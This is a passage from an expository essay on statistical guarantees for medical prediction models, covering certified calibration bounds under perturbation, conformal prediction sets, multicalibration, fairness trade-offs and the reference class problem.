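Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 MedMNIST medical image collections, with four networks and five kinds of perturbation. They set R to 0.1, which is very small. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a 28 × 28 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about half a brightness level. They computed the bounds on validation images and compared them with the gaps measured on perturbed test images.

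On the eight datasets whose validation and test images were alike, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. Bounds from two simpler methods, which used the error measured on perturbed validation images, held in fewer than half. On three datasets of organ scans, where the training and test images differed, the new bound held far less often. For a ResNet18, it held in 57% of bins under random noise and 23% to 50% under adversarial perturbations. It held in more bins for the vision transformers, often 60% or more.

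The high success rate on the first eight collections is less impressive than it looks, because the bounds were very loose and even a bound of 100% would have held in every bin. For the ResNet18 and the two smaller transformers, the bound differed from the measured gap by an average of 32 to 59 percentage points. In a bin with scores near 50%, the gap can't be much more than 50 points, so a bound 45 points too high rules out almost nothing.

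### Two gaps in the proof

The gradient at one point doesn't limit how much a score can change nearby. Suppose the logit of a two-class network falls from 10 to 0 over a distance of 0.05. The confidence falls from 99.995% to 50%, but the gradient at the starting point is only about 0.009, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. For R = 0.1, the third term would allow a change of about 0.1 percentage points.

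Goodfellow (2018) had raised this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, against a method that samples gradients at many points around the image. If a network first rounds its inputs to a fixed set of levels, its output is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, so the sampled gradients are zero however large the jumps are. In Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Fillioux and colleagues describe the gradient as an approximation but still call the result certified. Their L is also the largest gradient among the validation cases, and a future patient's gradient could be larger.

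The other gap is in the sampling term, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality bounds the difference between the average of independent draws and its expected value, but Fillioux and colleagues apply it to the difference between a bin's accuracy before and after perturbation. That difference arises because perturbations change labels, so it isn't sampling error and doesn't shrink with more data.

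Suppose a bin contains 200 cases in which the top class has a score of 42%, the runner-up has 41%, and the top class is correct 42% of the time. A tiny perturbation of each correctly classified image can make the runner-up the top class. Accuracy then falls to zero while confidence stays near 42%, so the gap is about 42 points. But if a score can change by at most one point, the formula gives a bound of only 0 + 9.6 + 1, or 10.6 points.

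In bins above 50%, a valid sensitivity term would prevent the top class from changing, because a class that keeps more than half the probability remains the top class. The sampling argument therefore depends on a correct L in these bins, which the gradient doesn't provide. In bins below 50%, the argument fails even if L is correct.

The sampling term also causes a problem in practice. Some bins had so few cases that Fillioux and colleagues used one margin for all bins, although their formula gives a margin of 43 points for a bin with ten cases. They call the work an exploratory first step, and it shows how one could construct a bound for each bin. But they measured its success rate only on the perturbations they tried, so the rate is not guaranteed for all perturbations of that length.

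### What a strict certificate would take

Repairing the sensitivity term requires the local Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the gradient at every point within distance R of the image. Jordan and Dimakis proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can always estimate this constant tightly for networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple type of unit. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the constant over all inputs to within any factor is NP-hard even for three-layer networks.

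These results still allow valid upper limits that are sometimes loose. Multiplying the limits for individual layers is quick but usually gives a limit far larger than necessary. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes methods that track the possible range of values through the network and split difficult cases into smaller ones. These methods come close to the exact answer and work for somewhat larger networks, but they require a separate calculation for each image.

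Smoothing is more practical for a large network. A hospital would compute a label certificate and a confidence range for each audit case, then find the exact worst-case binned error. Replacing one audit case changes this error by at most 2/n, so the margin for sampling error is the same as in the acceptance rule above, 2.4 points for 10,000 cases. The hospital would also need to round the smoothed scores to a few output values, because otherwise the binned error could understate the ECE.

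The bound must also include cases without a certified label, each of which can add up to 1/n to the error. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) certified the labels of 70% of ImageNet images at a perturbation length of 0.14, using 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The other 30% could add 30 percentage points to the bound. The paper also proposes a certificate that needs only 51 evaluations of the network per image. It guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of images are approved even though a perturbation has changed their label. This might be good enough here, since calibration error is also an average, but the certificate covers only labels and provides no confidence ranges.

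The hospital would have to run the network a billion times to score 100,000 noisy copies of each of 10,000 audit images, which would take about 12 days at 1,000 images per second. Using 2,000 copies of each image would take less than six hours, but the sampling error in each average score could be about 4 percentage points instead of 0.6.

The resulting bound would probably still be too high to use. Among the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks that Emde and colleagues tested, the lowest estimate of the worst binned error was about 10%, at a perturbation length of only 0.05. A strict bound based on the same ranges can't be lower, so none of these networks would meet a 3% threshold. The hospital may do better by controlling who can alter its images. If attackers can alter at most 0.5% of them in total, d is at most 0.5% and the ECE can rise by at most one percentage point, however large the perturbations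 are.

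## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

The guarantees so far concern a model's probabilities. A hospital could instead ask for a short list of diagnoses that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. Such a list is called a prediction set, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed from the late 1990s, guarantees a chosen level of coverage for any network.

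### Split conformal prediction

The most common version leaves the trained network unchanged and uses n labelled cases that played no part in training. For a target coverage of 1 − α, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the network's probability for that answer.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each held-out case.
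3. Take the kth smallest of these scores as the cut-off, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose a hospital has 999 held-out patients with skin conditions and wants 90% coverage. Then k is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis the network gives a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives 60% for psoriasis, 30% for eczema and 10% for melanoma, the set is {psoriasis, eczema}. With fewer than nine held-out patients, k would exceed n, and the method would have to return every diagnosis.

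The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. It assumes that the held-out patients and the new patient are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 patients is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at or below the cut-off exactly when it is among the 900 smallest of all 1,000 scores, so

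P(the set contains the true diagnosis) = 900/1,000 = 90%.

For other values of n and α, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

This argument holds for any network and any score, but the size of the sets depends on how good they are. If the network's outputs were random numbers unrelated to the diagnosis, each of the three possible diagnoses would be in the set 90% of the time, and the sets would contain 2.7 diagnoses on average.

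### Coverage for one held-out sample

Like the Venn–Abers guarantee, the 90% is an average over possible held-out samples. For the one sample that the hospital has, the coverage among future patients may be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the exact distribution for independent draws without ties. In this example it is a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of

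√(0.9 × 0.1/1,001) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of held-out samples therefore give a coverage between 88% and 92%.

A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its own sample gives at least 90% coverage can use a slightly higher cut-off. According to the Beta distribution, the 915th smallest score is enough. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) restates a simpler formula, which raises the target by √(ln 20/(2n)), or 3.9 points here, and so gives larger sets than necessary.

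These results are specific to the split method. Full conformal prediction uses all the data both to fit the model and to set the cut-off, but it has to refit the model for every candidate answer. Its average coverage is also guaranteed, but its coverage for a particular sample can be zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* constructs a contrived score for which this happens in nearly a fraction α of samples.

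### Why this works for any network

For each held-out patient, the hospital can check whether a given cut-off would have included the correct diagnosis in the set. Calibration depends on the true frequency at each score, which the hospital can't observe when a score occurs only once. This is why informative prediction sets are possible for any network, as Gupta and colleagues note, although distribution-free calibration is not.

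But a prediction set is built to contain the outcome, not to estimate its probability. Suppose a yes-or-no outcome is a fair coin toss for every patient, and let b be the share of patients whose set contains both answers. Every other set contains at most one answer, so it contains the outcome at most half the time, and coverage is at most b + (1 − b)/2. For coverage to reach 90%, b must be at least 80%. More data or a better network can't change this. Barber concludes that coverage is not a meaningful target for yes-or-no outcomes this noisy, and recommends trying to estimate the probability instead.

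Prediction sets can also have high coverage while missing every case of a rare disease. If 2% of patients have cancer, giving everyone the set {no cancer} achieves 98% coverage. Split conformal prediction can fail in a similar way. If the cut-off is 0.05, an answer needs a probability of at least 95% to enter the set, so a patient with a 20% probability of cancer gets an empty set.

Using a separate cut-off for each answer solves part of this problem. To decide whether "cancer" belongs in a patient's set, the hospital compares the patient's score for "cancer" only with the scores of held-out patients who had cancer. The same proof then guarantees 90% coverage among patients with cancer and, separately, among those without it. If 20 held-out patients had cancer, the cut-off for "cancer" is the 19th smallest of their scores. Coverage among patients with cancer then varies from one held-out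 sample to another, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses separate cut-offs of this kind to distinguish Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls. Because the records have gaps, one version computes a set under each of 21 scenarios and returns every diagnosis that appears in any of these sets. This keeps diagnoses that are plausible only under some assumptions, but it can make the sets larger.

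### Uneven coverage

Average coverage can hide large differences between patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in nine tenths of the population and for 45% in the remaining tenth, the average is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. According to Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, applied papers occasionally wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

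A patient would want at least 90% coverage among people with exactly the same inputs. Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution if the inputs are continuous. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof.

Let x be any scan and y any diagnosis, however implausible. Suppose we change the population so that one patient in a million has exactly the scan x and the diagnosis y. No exact scan had a positive probability in the original population, so in the changed one a patient with scan x has diagnosis y with probability 1. The guarantee holds for the changed population too, so the set for x must contain y with probability at least 90%. But the chance that 999 held-out cases include any of the added patients is below 0.1%, so in the original population the set for x must contain y with probability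 at least 89.9%. Making the added patients rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like.

Every diagnosis must therefore be in the set for every scan at least 90% of the time. With 1,000 possible diagnoses, the average set contains at least 900 of them. A method that ignored the data and listed every diagnosis 90% of the time and none otherwise would meet the same guarantee with sets no larger on average. For numerical outcomes such as blood pressure, the expected length of the interval is infinite. These results hold for every distribution with continuous inputs, so a method with this guarantee can't give short lists even when the diagnosis is easy. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility differently, by rewriting coverage for each input as average coverage over a larger class of distributions.

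### Guarantees for groups

One might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use sets with 99.5% average coverage. These sets miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall in one tenth of the population, they affect at most 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical outcomes, no method can meet the requirement with substantially shorter intervals on average. The requirement applies to every such group, including groups that nobody could identify from the data.

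If the hospital names a few groups in advance and they don't overlap, it can use a separate cut-off for each. In the example above, this would raise the coverage in the worst-served tenth from 45% to at least 90%, by giving those patients larger sets. However, each cut-off is then based on a smaller sample, which makes coverage more variable. With 100 held-out patients in that group, its coverage varies from one held-out sample to another with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

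Overlapping groups, such as women and patients over 70, require a different method. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes one approach, quantile regression, which fits a cut-off that varies with the input. If the cut-off includes an adjustment for each group, about 90% of the scores in every group lie at or below the best-fitting cut-off, because otherwise a different adjustment would fit better.

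*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this idea to groups defined by a second model, which estimates how reliable the classifier is on each input. Splitting the inputs at estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives six partly overlapping groups, one below and one above each threshold. This focuses the guarantee on inputs where the classifier is likely to be wrong, but it can't protect a badly served group that the second model fails to identify.

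### Weighted sets for a new population

A change in the mix of patients breaks exchangeability. If the sets cover 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, average coverage is 90% when two thirds of patients are younger, but 85% at a new hospital where two thirds are older. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for this under covariate shift, by giving each held-out score the same kind of weight as in weighted binning. The cut-off is then calculated from the weighted scores, with an allowance for the new patient's own weight.

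*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that this guarantee is exact when the weights are known. Unlike the bound for weighted binning, it needs no margin that grows with the range of the weights. But hospitals usually have to estimate the weights here too.

Weighting also restores only average coverage. In the example, a higher cut-off could bring overall coverage back to 90% while coverage for older patients remained below 90%. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) makes this point more generally and proposes weights that also aim to make coverage more even across inputs.

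### Choosing an action from a set or a probability

A user who wants the lowest average loss can act on a calibrated probability as though it were the true one, but a prediction set doesn't come with such a rule. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that sets suit a different user, who wants to be 90% sure of a result at or above some level and wants that level to be as high as possible. They prove that this user should choose the action whose worst result within the set is best. The rule is optimal in the worst case over all distributions for which the sets have the promised average coverage, so it does not require coverage for each patient.

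This rule can be dangerous when a rare outcome is very harmful. Suppose that, for the patient with the set {psoriasis, eczema}, an ointment incurs no loss for either condition but a loss of 100 for melanoma, while a biopsy always incurs a loss of 2. Within the set, the worst loss is 0 for the ointment and 2 for the biopsy, so the rule recommends the ointment. Melanoma doesn't affect the choice because it isn't in the set. Kiyani and colleagues also show how to choose the sets with the user's utilities in mind, but the aim still doesn't limit how bad the remaining 10% of results can be.

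Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimize the largest average loss that is compatible with the coverage. For a given action this is

L_in + α (L_out − L_in)₊,

where L_in and L_out are the action's worst losses inside and outside the set. The ointment now has a value of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the biopsy a value of 2, so the doctor orders the biopsy. The derivation assumes that the set has 90% coverage for this particular patient, which no useful distribution-free method can guarantee. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to ordinary conformal sets anyway, and report fewer critical mistakes in tests that included medical diagnosis.

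Given a calibrated probability of melanoma, the doctor would order the biopsy if that probability exceeded 2%. The set {psoriasis, eczema} is the same for a patient whose true risk is 0.5% and one whose true risk is 8%, so any rule based on the set alone makes the wrong choice for one of them. Hullman and colleagues make the related criticism that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. One could compute sets at many coverage levels and try to read probabilities from them, but *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues that this requires an extra step that can be done in more than one way.

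The best argument for prediction sets is that they need far less data when there are many possible answers. Hullman and colleagues point out that the number of cases needed to calibrate a whole vector of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of classes. With ten diagnoses and probabilities rounded to multiples of 10%, there are 92,378 possible vectors, and a hospital would have to check the frequencies for each one the model uses. Split conformal prediction, by contrast, estimates only a single cut-off. Sets can also help a doctor who isn't choosing by expected loss. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

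A doctor who is worried about one disease and knows the threshold for acting needs only the calibrated probability of that disease, not the whole vector. Histogram binning can provide that probability with a guarantee. When there are many possible diagnoses and no fixed threshold, a prediction set is more realistic.

Both kinds of output use only the information the network has. Hullman and colleagues consider a doctor who also talks to the patient and learns something that isn't in the record. If that information predicts the disease better than the network's inputs do, the doctor can make worse decisions by following even a perfectly calibrated probability than by relying on their own judgement.

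## What calibration leaves open about groups and single cases

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% probability of cancer, but half of them have a true risk of 2% and the other half a true risk of 18%. We expect about 10 cancers in the first half and 90 in the second, or 100 in total, so the forecast is calibrated. A doctor who treats only patients with a predicted probability of at least 15% will treat nobody. This is right for the 500 patients at 2% risk and wrong for the 500 at 18%, who are expected to have about nine tenths of the cancers.

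The doctor is using the forecast correctly. With only the score, the alternative is to treat everybody, which is worse on average because the overall risk is below 15%. To do better, the doctor needs a way to tell the two halves apart.

### Different risks behind the same score

Q is a patient's true risk, meaning the frequency of cancer among all patients with exactly the same inputs, and C, as before, is the true frequency at a given score. The grouping loss is the average of (Q − C)². Every patient in the example has a true risk 8 percentage points away from 10%, so the grouping loss is 0.08² = 0.0064.

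The grouping loss is one of two parts of the sharpness term in the Brier score:

E[(C − Y)²] = E[(Q − C)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

In the example this is 0.09 = 0.0064 + 0.0836, where the first term is the grouping loss and the second is randomness that no model with these inputs could remove. Although the grouping loss is much the smaller term, it makes half of the treatment decisions wrong.

Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because any map applied to the scores gives patients with the same score the same output. A one-to-one map leaves the grouping loss unchanged, and a map that merges scores with different frequencies increases it.

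Nobody observes Q, but *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a way to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. The method uses a decision tree to split cases with similar scores into regions where the network is right more or less often, then measures the frequencies in those regions on separate data. Even an imperfect split reveals part of the spread. If one region contained 80% of the low-risk patients and 20% of the high-risk ones, and the other region the rest, the frequencies would be 5.2% and 14.8%. Their average squared distance from 10% is 0.0023, so the grouping loss is at least that large. Sampling noise and differences in score within each bin both make the estimate too high, so it needs a correction for each.

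Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. For the network ConvNeXt Tiny, isotonic regression reduced the squared calibration error from 0.017 to 0.000, but the lower bound on the grouping loss rose from 0.036 to 0.039. The recalibrated confidence still differed from the network's true chance of being right by a root-mean-square of at least 20 percentage points. The network was overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, and these errors cancelled in the average.

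On ordinary ImageNet photographs, no network had an estimated bound above 0.003. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with a bound of 0.000 on topics from its training data and 0.015 on new ones. The problem therefore seems worse when the data have changed, although a bound near zero may only mean that the tree failed to find the right regions.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues would like to add an upper bound, which could show that a model has little grouping loss. Such a bound can't be useful without assumptions because, as with continuous scores, the data can't rule out that each scan determines the outcome. Every risk would then be 0 or 100%, and the grouping loss in the example would be 0.09 instead of 0.0064.

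### Multicalibration

If a hospital can name the groups whose risks might differ, it can check calibration within each one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a specified collection. The groups may overlap and may be very numerous, such as every combination of four attributes in a patient's record.

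Concern about discrimination motivated multicalibration. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The forecast would be calibrated within the community, but the lender would turn away members who could repay. Multicalibration rules this out if the data identify those members and their group is in the collection of groups it covers.

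The algorithm corrects an existing model step by step:

1. Sort the predictions into levels, for example 0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on.
2. For each group and level, compare the average prediction with the frequency of the event, skipping combinations with too few cases.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the predictions for those cases by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
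4. Repeat until no such difference remains.

Suppose the high-risk patients in the example are all smokers and the others are all non-smokers. The algorithm finds that smokers with a score of 10% have a frequency of 18%, so it raises their predictions by 8 points. It then lowers the non-smokers' predictions to 2%. These two corrections remove all of the grouping loss.

With overlapping groups, one fix can spoil another. Raising the predictions for smokers may make those for patients over 70 too high, so the algorithm has to come back to the older patients. It can't go on like this forever, because every fix lowers the squared error. Let w be the share of cases affected, and let d be the average of Y − f(X) among them. Adding d to their predictions reduces the squared error of each case by

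(Y − f(X))² − (Y − f(X) − d)² = 2d(Y − f(X)) − d².

The average of Y − f(X) is d, so the average reduction among these cases is 2d² − d² = d². Over the whole population, the squared error falls by at least wd². (Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 can only reduce it further.)

If each fix affects at least 5% of cases and closes a gap of at least 0.1, it lowers the squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The squared error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 2,000 fixes. If the algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everybody, the initial squared error is 0.25 and the limit is 500 fixes.

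The same calculation shows that multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the squared loss only decreases, provided we accept a more complicated model.

### The data it needs

The calculation uses the true frequencies, which the hospital has to estimate. Each fix changes which patients are at which level, so the algorithm's next comparison depends on what it found earlier in the same data. After many such comparisons, it may be correcting random features of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the estimates and by withholding the estimate when the current prediction is close enough.

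With tolerance α and groups that each make up at least a share γ of the population, their method needs on the order of

ln(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5)

labelled cases, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With α and γ both 0.1 and 1,000 groups, this is about 69 million. A million groups would only double the figure, but halving the tolerance would multiply it by 45. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a hospital with less data can still run the algorithm and audit the result group by group.

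Computing time is another limit. The basic algorithm checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that avoiding this is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains a good one. That problem has no known efficient solution in general.

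### When it improves on ordinary training

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran two kinds of multicalibration algorithm more than 45,000 times, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. They measured the worst group's calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE. For simple neural networks on four of five tabular datasets, multicalibration reduced this error by 0.01 or less, or not at all. On mortgage data, it reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.07 across several kinds of model, probably because the models were worse calibrated to begin with.

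For larger networks on images and text, the original algorithm helped in five of six cases. A vision transformer that classified tissue samples improved from 0.07 to 0.02. But ordinary isotonic regression, which does not use group information, sometimes did as well or better.

| Error in the worst group | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
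| DistilBERT, online comments | 6.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 9.4% | 4.7% | 7.8% |

In the second row, multicalibration also lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%, probably partly because the algorithm, like ordinary recalibration, needs held-out cases that could otherwise have been used to train the network. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) also attributes the drop to the repeated rounding of predictions into levels.

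*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the rounding and the list of groups. It trains a series of decision trees on the original features, with the current prediction as an extra feature. A tree can therefore isolate, say, older smokers with scores near 10% without anyone specifying that group in advance. The method repeats this with the new predictions and stops when another round would increase the loss on validation data.

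On 11 tabular datasets, starting from logistic regression models, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. This measure divides each group's error by its sampling noise, so it reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration more than the size of the miscalibration. On groups the experimenters specified in advance, MCGrad's average reduction was 54%, only slightly more than the 51% achieved by another method that was given the list of groups.

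Meta uses MCGrad, and in live tests there it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Unlike Platt scaling, MCGrad effectively trains a second model on all the features and can also improve the ranking of cases. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better calibration within groups.

### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

A model can be calibrated in two groups and still make very different errors in them. In this example, each group has 1,000 people, and doctors treat everyone with a score above 50%.

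| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80%: ill, healthy | 400, 100 | 80, 20 |
| Score of 20%: ill, healthy | 100, 400 | 180, 720 |
| Share who are ill | 50% | 26% |
| Ill people left untreated | 20% | 69% |
| Healthy people treated | 20% | 2.7% |

In both groups, 80% of the people with a score of 80% are ill, and so are 20% of those with a score of 20%. But an ill person in group B is more than three times as likely to go untreated as one in the other group.

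Two papers from 2016, one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan and one by Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that conflicts like this are unavoidable when the share of ill people differs. Kleinberg and his coauthors asked for the average score of ill people to be the same in both groups, and likewise for healthy people. Call these averages x and y, and let b be the share of a group who are ill. In a calibrated group the average score equals b, so

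bx + (1 − b)y = b, and therefore b/(1 − b) = y/(1 − x).

Suppose a model is calibrated in both groups. If the average score of positive cases, x, and the average score of negative cases, y, are the same in both groups, then the base rate, b, must be the same too, unless the model is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Chouldechova's version of this result concerns the error rates of yes-or-no decisions.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem in the table. To treat 80% of the ill people in group B, doctors would have to treat everyone with a score of 80% and about 71% of the others, chosen by lottery. They would then also treat 72% of the healthy people in group B, compared with 20% in group A. With these scores, the hospital can equalize both error rates only by making worse decisions in group A.

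Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. These forecasts are about as good as possible, since nobody could have identified the sunny days beforehand. But the mayor of the rainy city can complain that the forecaster gave its sunny days an 80% chance of rain and the other city's sunny days only 20%. The forecaster could have treated those days alike only by ignoring the real difference between the cities.

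Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the medical example of Tay–Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalizing the false positive rates would mean understating the risk for the group that needs the warning most. They would instead have the model predict accurately within each population, even if more healthy Ashkenazi Jews then get a false alarm.

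This reply is convincing when the outcome is a disease with a known genetic cause. It is weaker when past discrimination affects the outcome, as when low wages make people less likely to repay a loan. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that in such cases one may want equal error rates, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, as a deliberate correction. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) keeps the scores multicalibrated and applies the fairness constraint afterwards, when turning scores into decisions, even if the groups overlap. The theorem still applies, but the hospital can see what it loses by imposing the constraint.

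### The reference class problem

Someone still has to choose the groups within which a model should be calibrated. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect model is miscalibrated on some group, such as the cases it gets wrong. Calibration in every conceivable group would therefore require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict the groups to those that a simple computation can identify from the data available when the prediction is made. This excludes "patients who later turn out to be ill" but leaves an enormous number of possible groups.

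Calibration in several groups also doesn't guarantee calibration where they overlap. Suppose a model gives every patient a score of 10%, and there are equal numbers of older smokers, younger smokers, older non-smokers and younger non-smokers. Older smokers and younger non-smokers have a risk of 18%, and the other two subgroups have a risk of 2%. The average risk is then 10% among smokers, non-smokers, older patients and younger patients. The model is calibrated in all four groups, but its score is 8 percentage points off for every patient.

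Philosophers know this difficulty as the reference class problem. Any person belongs to indefinitely many classes, as John Venn noted in 1866, and the event may have a different frequency in each of them. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But a hospital may have good statistics for smokers and for people over 70 and almost none for people who are both, in which case there is no single narrowest class. If we keep adding details, the class eventually contains only one patient, and the frequency in it is 0 or 1. (Coverage for every exact input, discussed under prediction sets, fails for a similar reason.)

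Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem doesn't only affect people who define probability as a frequency, because people who hold other interpretations also have to choose which information about a case to condition on. More data allow narrower classes, but the hospital still has to decide which attributes to record. If nobody records smoking, an algorithm can find the smokers only through other information related to it.

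### Is calibration a sensible standard?

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid considered a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them by those laws as outcomes arrive. Each day, the forecaster states the probability of rain given everything seen so far. Dawid proved that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must be just as certain of being calibrated on any infinite set of days chosen by a rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as all days with a forecast near 30%.

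The proof relies on the forecaster's own expectation that the next error, y − p, will be zero on average, whatever has happened before. Errors on different days are then uncorrelated, so the average error over n selected days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 days.

Dawid thought the theorem had destructive implications for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster is convinced that every day has an independent 30% chance of rain, and it then rains on half of 10,000 days. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts were too low, but this forecaster's own probabilities require another forecast of 30% the next day. A more flexible forecaster would learn from the record, yet some other sequence would still make their forecasts miscalibrated. The adversary in the sequential game can produce such a sequence against any forecaster who doesn't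 randomize. A coherent forecaster has to be certain that no such sequence will occur.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld took the theorem as a reason to distrust calibration. He argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that long-run calibration gives no grounds for preferring one coherent forecaster to another, because each is already sure of being calibrated.

He also objected that a calibration score rewards forecasters in the short run for ignoring what they know, as in the earlier example where always saying 50% scored better than reporting the true probabilities.

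Seidenfeld's other objection concerns connected outcomes. Suppose a doctor estimates a 70% probability of infection for each of 100 patients, and all the infections depend on whether a particular virus strain has reached the town. The observed frequency of infection will be close to 0% or 100%, even if 70% was a sensible estimate.

The long-run objection has less force against an audit, where the hospital doesn't rely on the forecaster's own probabilities. The audit assumes independent draws from a population, and under that assumption a miscalibrated model can fail it. The other two objections still apply. Outbreaks violate the independence assumption, and choosing the model with the lowest calibration error can mean choosing a less informative one. Foster and Vohra's forecasting method is an extreme case, since it achieves calibration on any sequence without using any knowledge of meteorology.

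### When two calibrated models disagree

Suppose model A uses only a scan and model B uses only a blood test. The four kinds of patient below are equally common.

| Scan | Blood test | True frequency | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Positive | Negative | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Negative | Positive | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Negative | Negative | 10% | 20% | 30% |

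Both models are calibrated. Among patients with a positive scan, the frequency is the average of 70% and 50%, which matches model A's prediction of 60%. Among patients with a negative blood test, it is the average of 50% and 10%, which matches model B's prediction of 30%. For a patient with a positive scan and a negative blood test, model A therefore predicts 60% and model B predicts 30%, but the frequency among patients with both results is 50%.

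Dawid showed in 1985 that if two computable forecasting methods are both calibrated on every selection of days that a computer program could make in advance, their forecasts must eventually agree. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein turned a similar idea into a practical procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). They use the disagreement between two models to find a group on which at least one of them is wrong.

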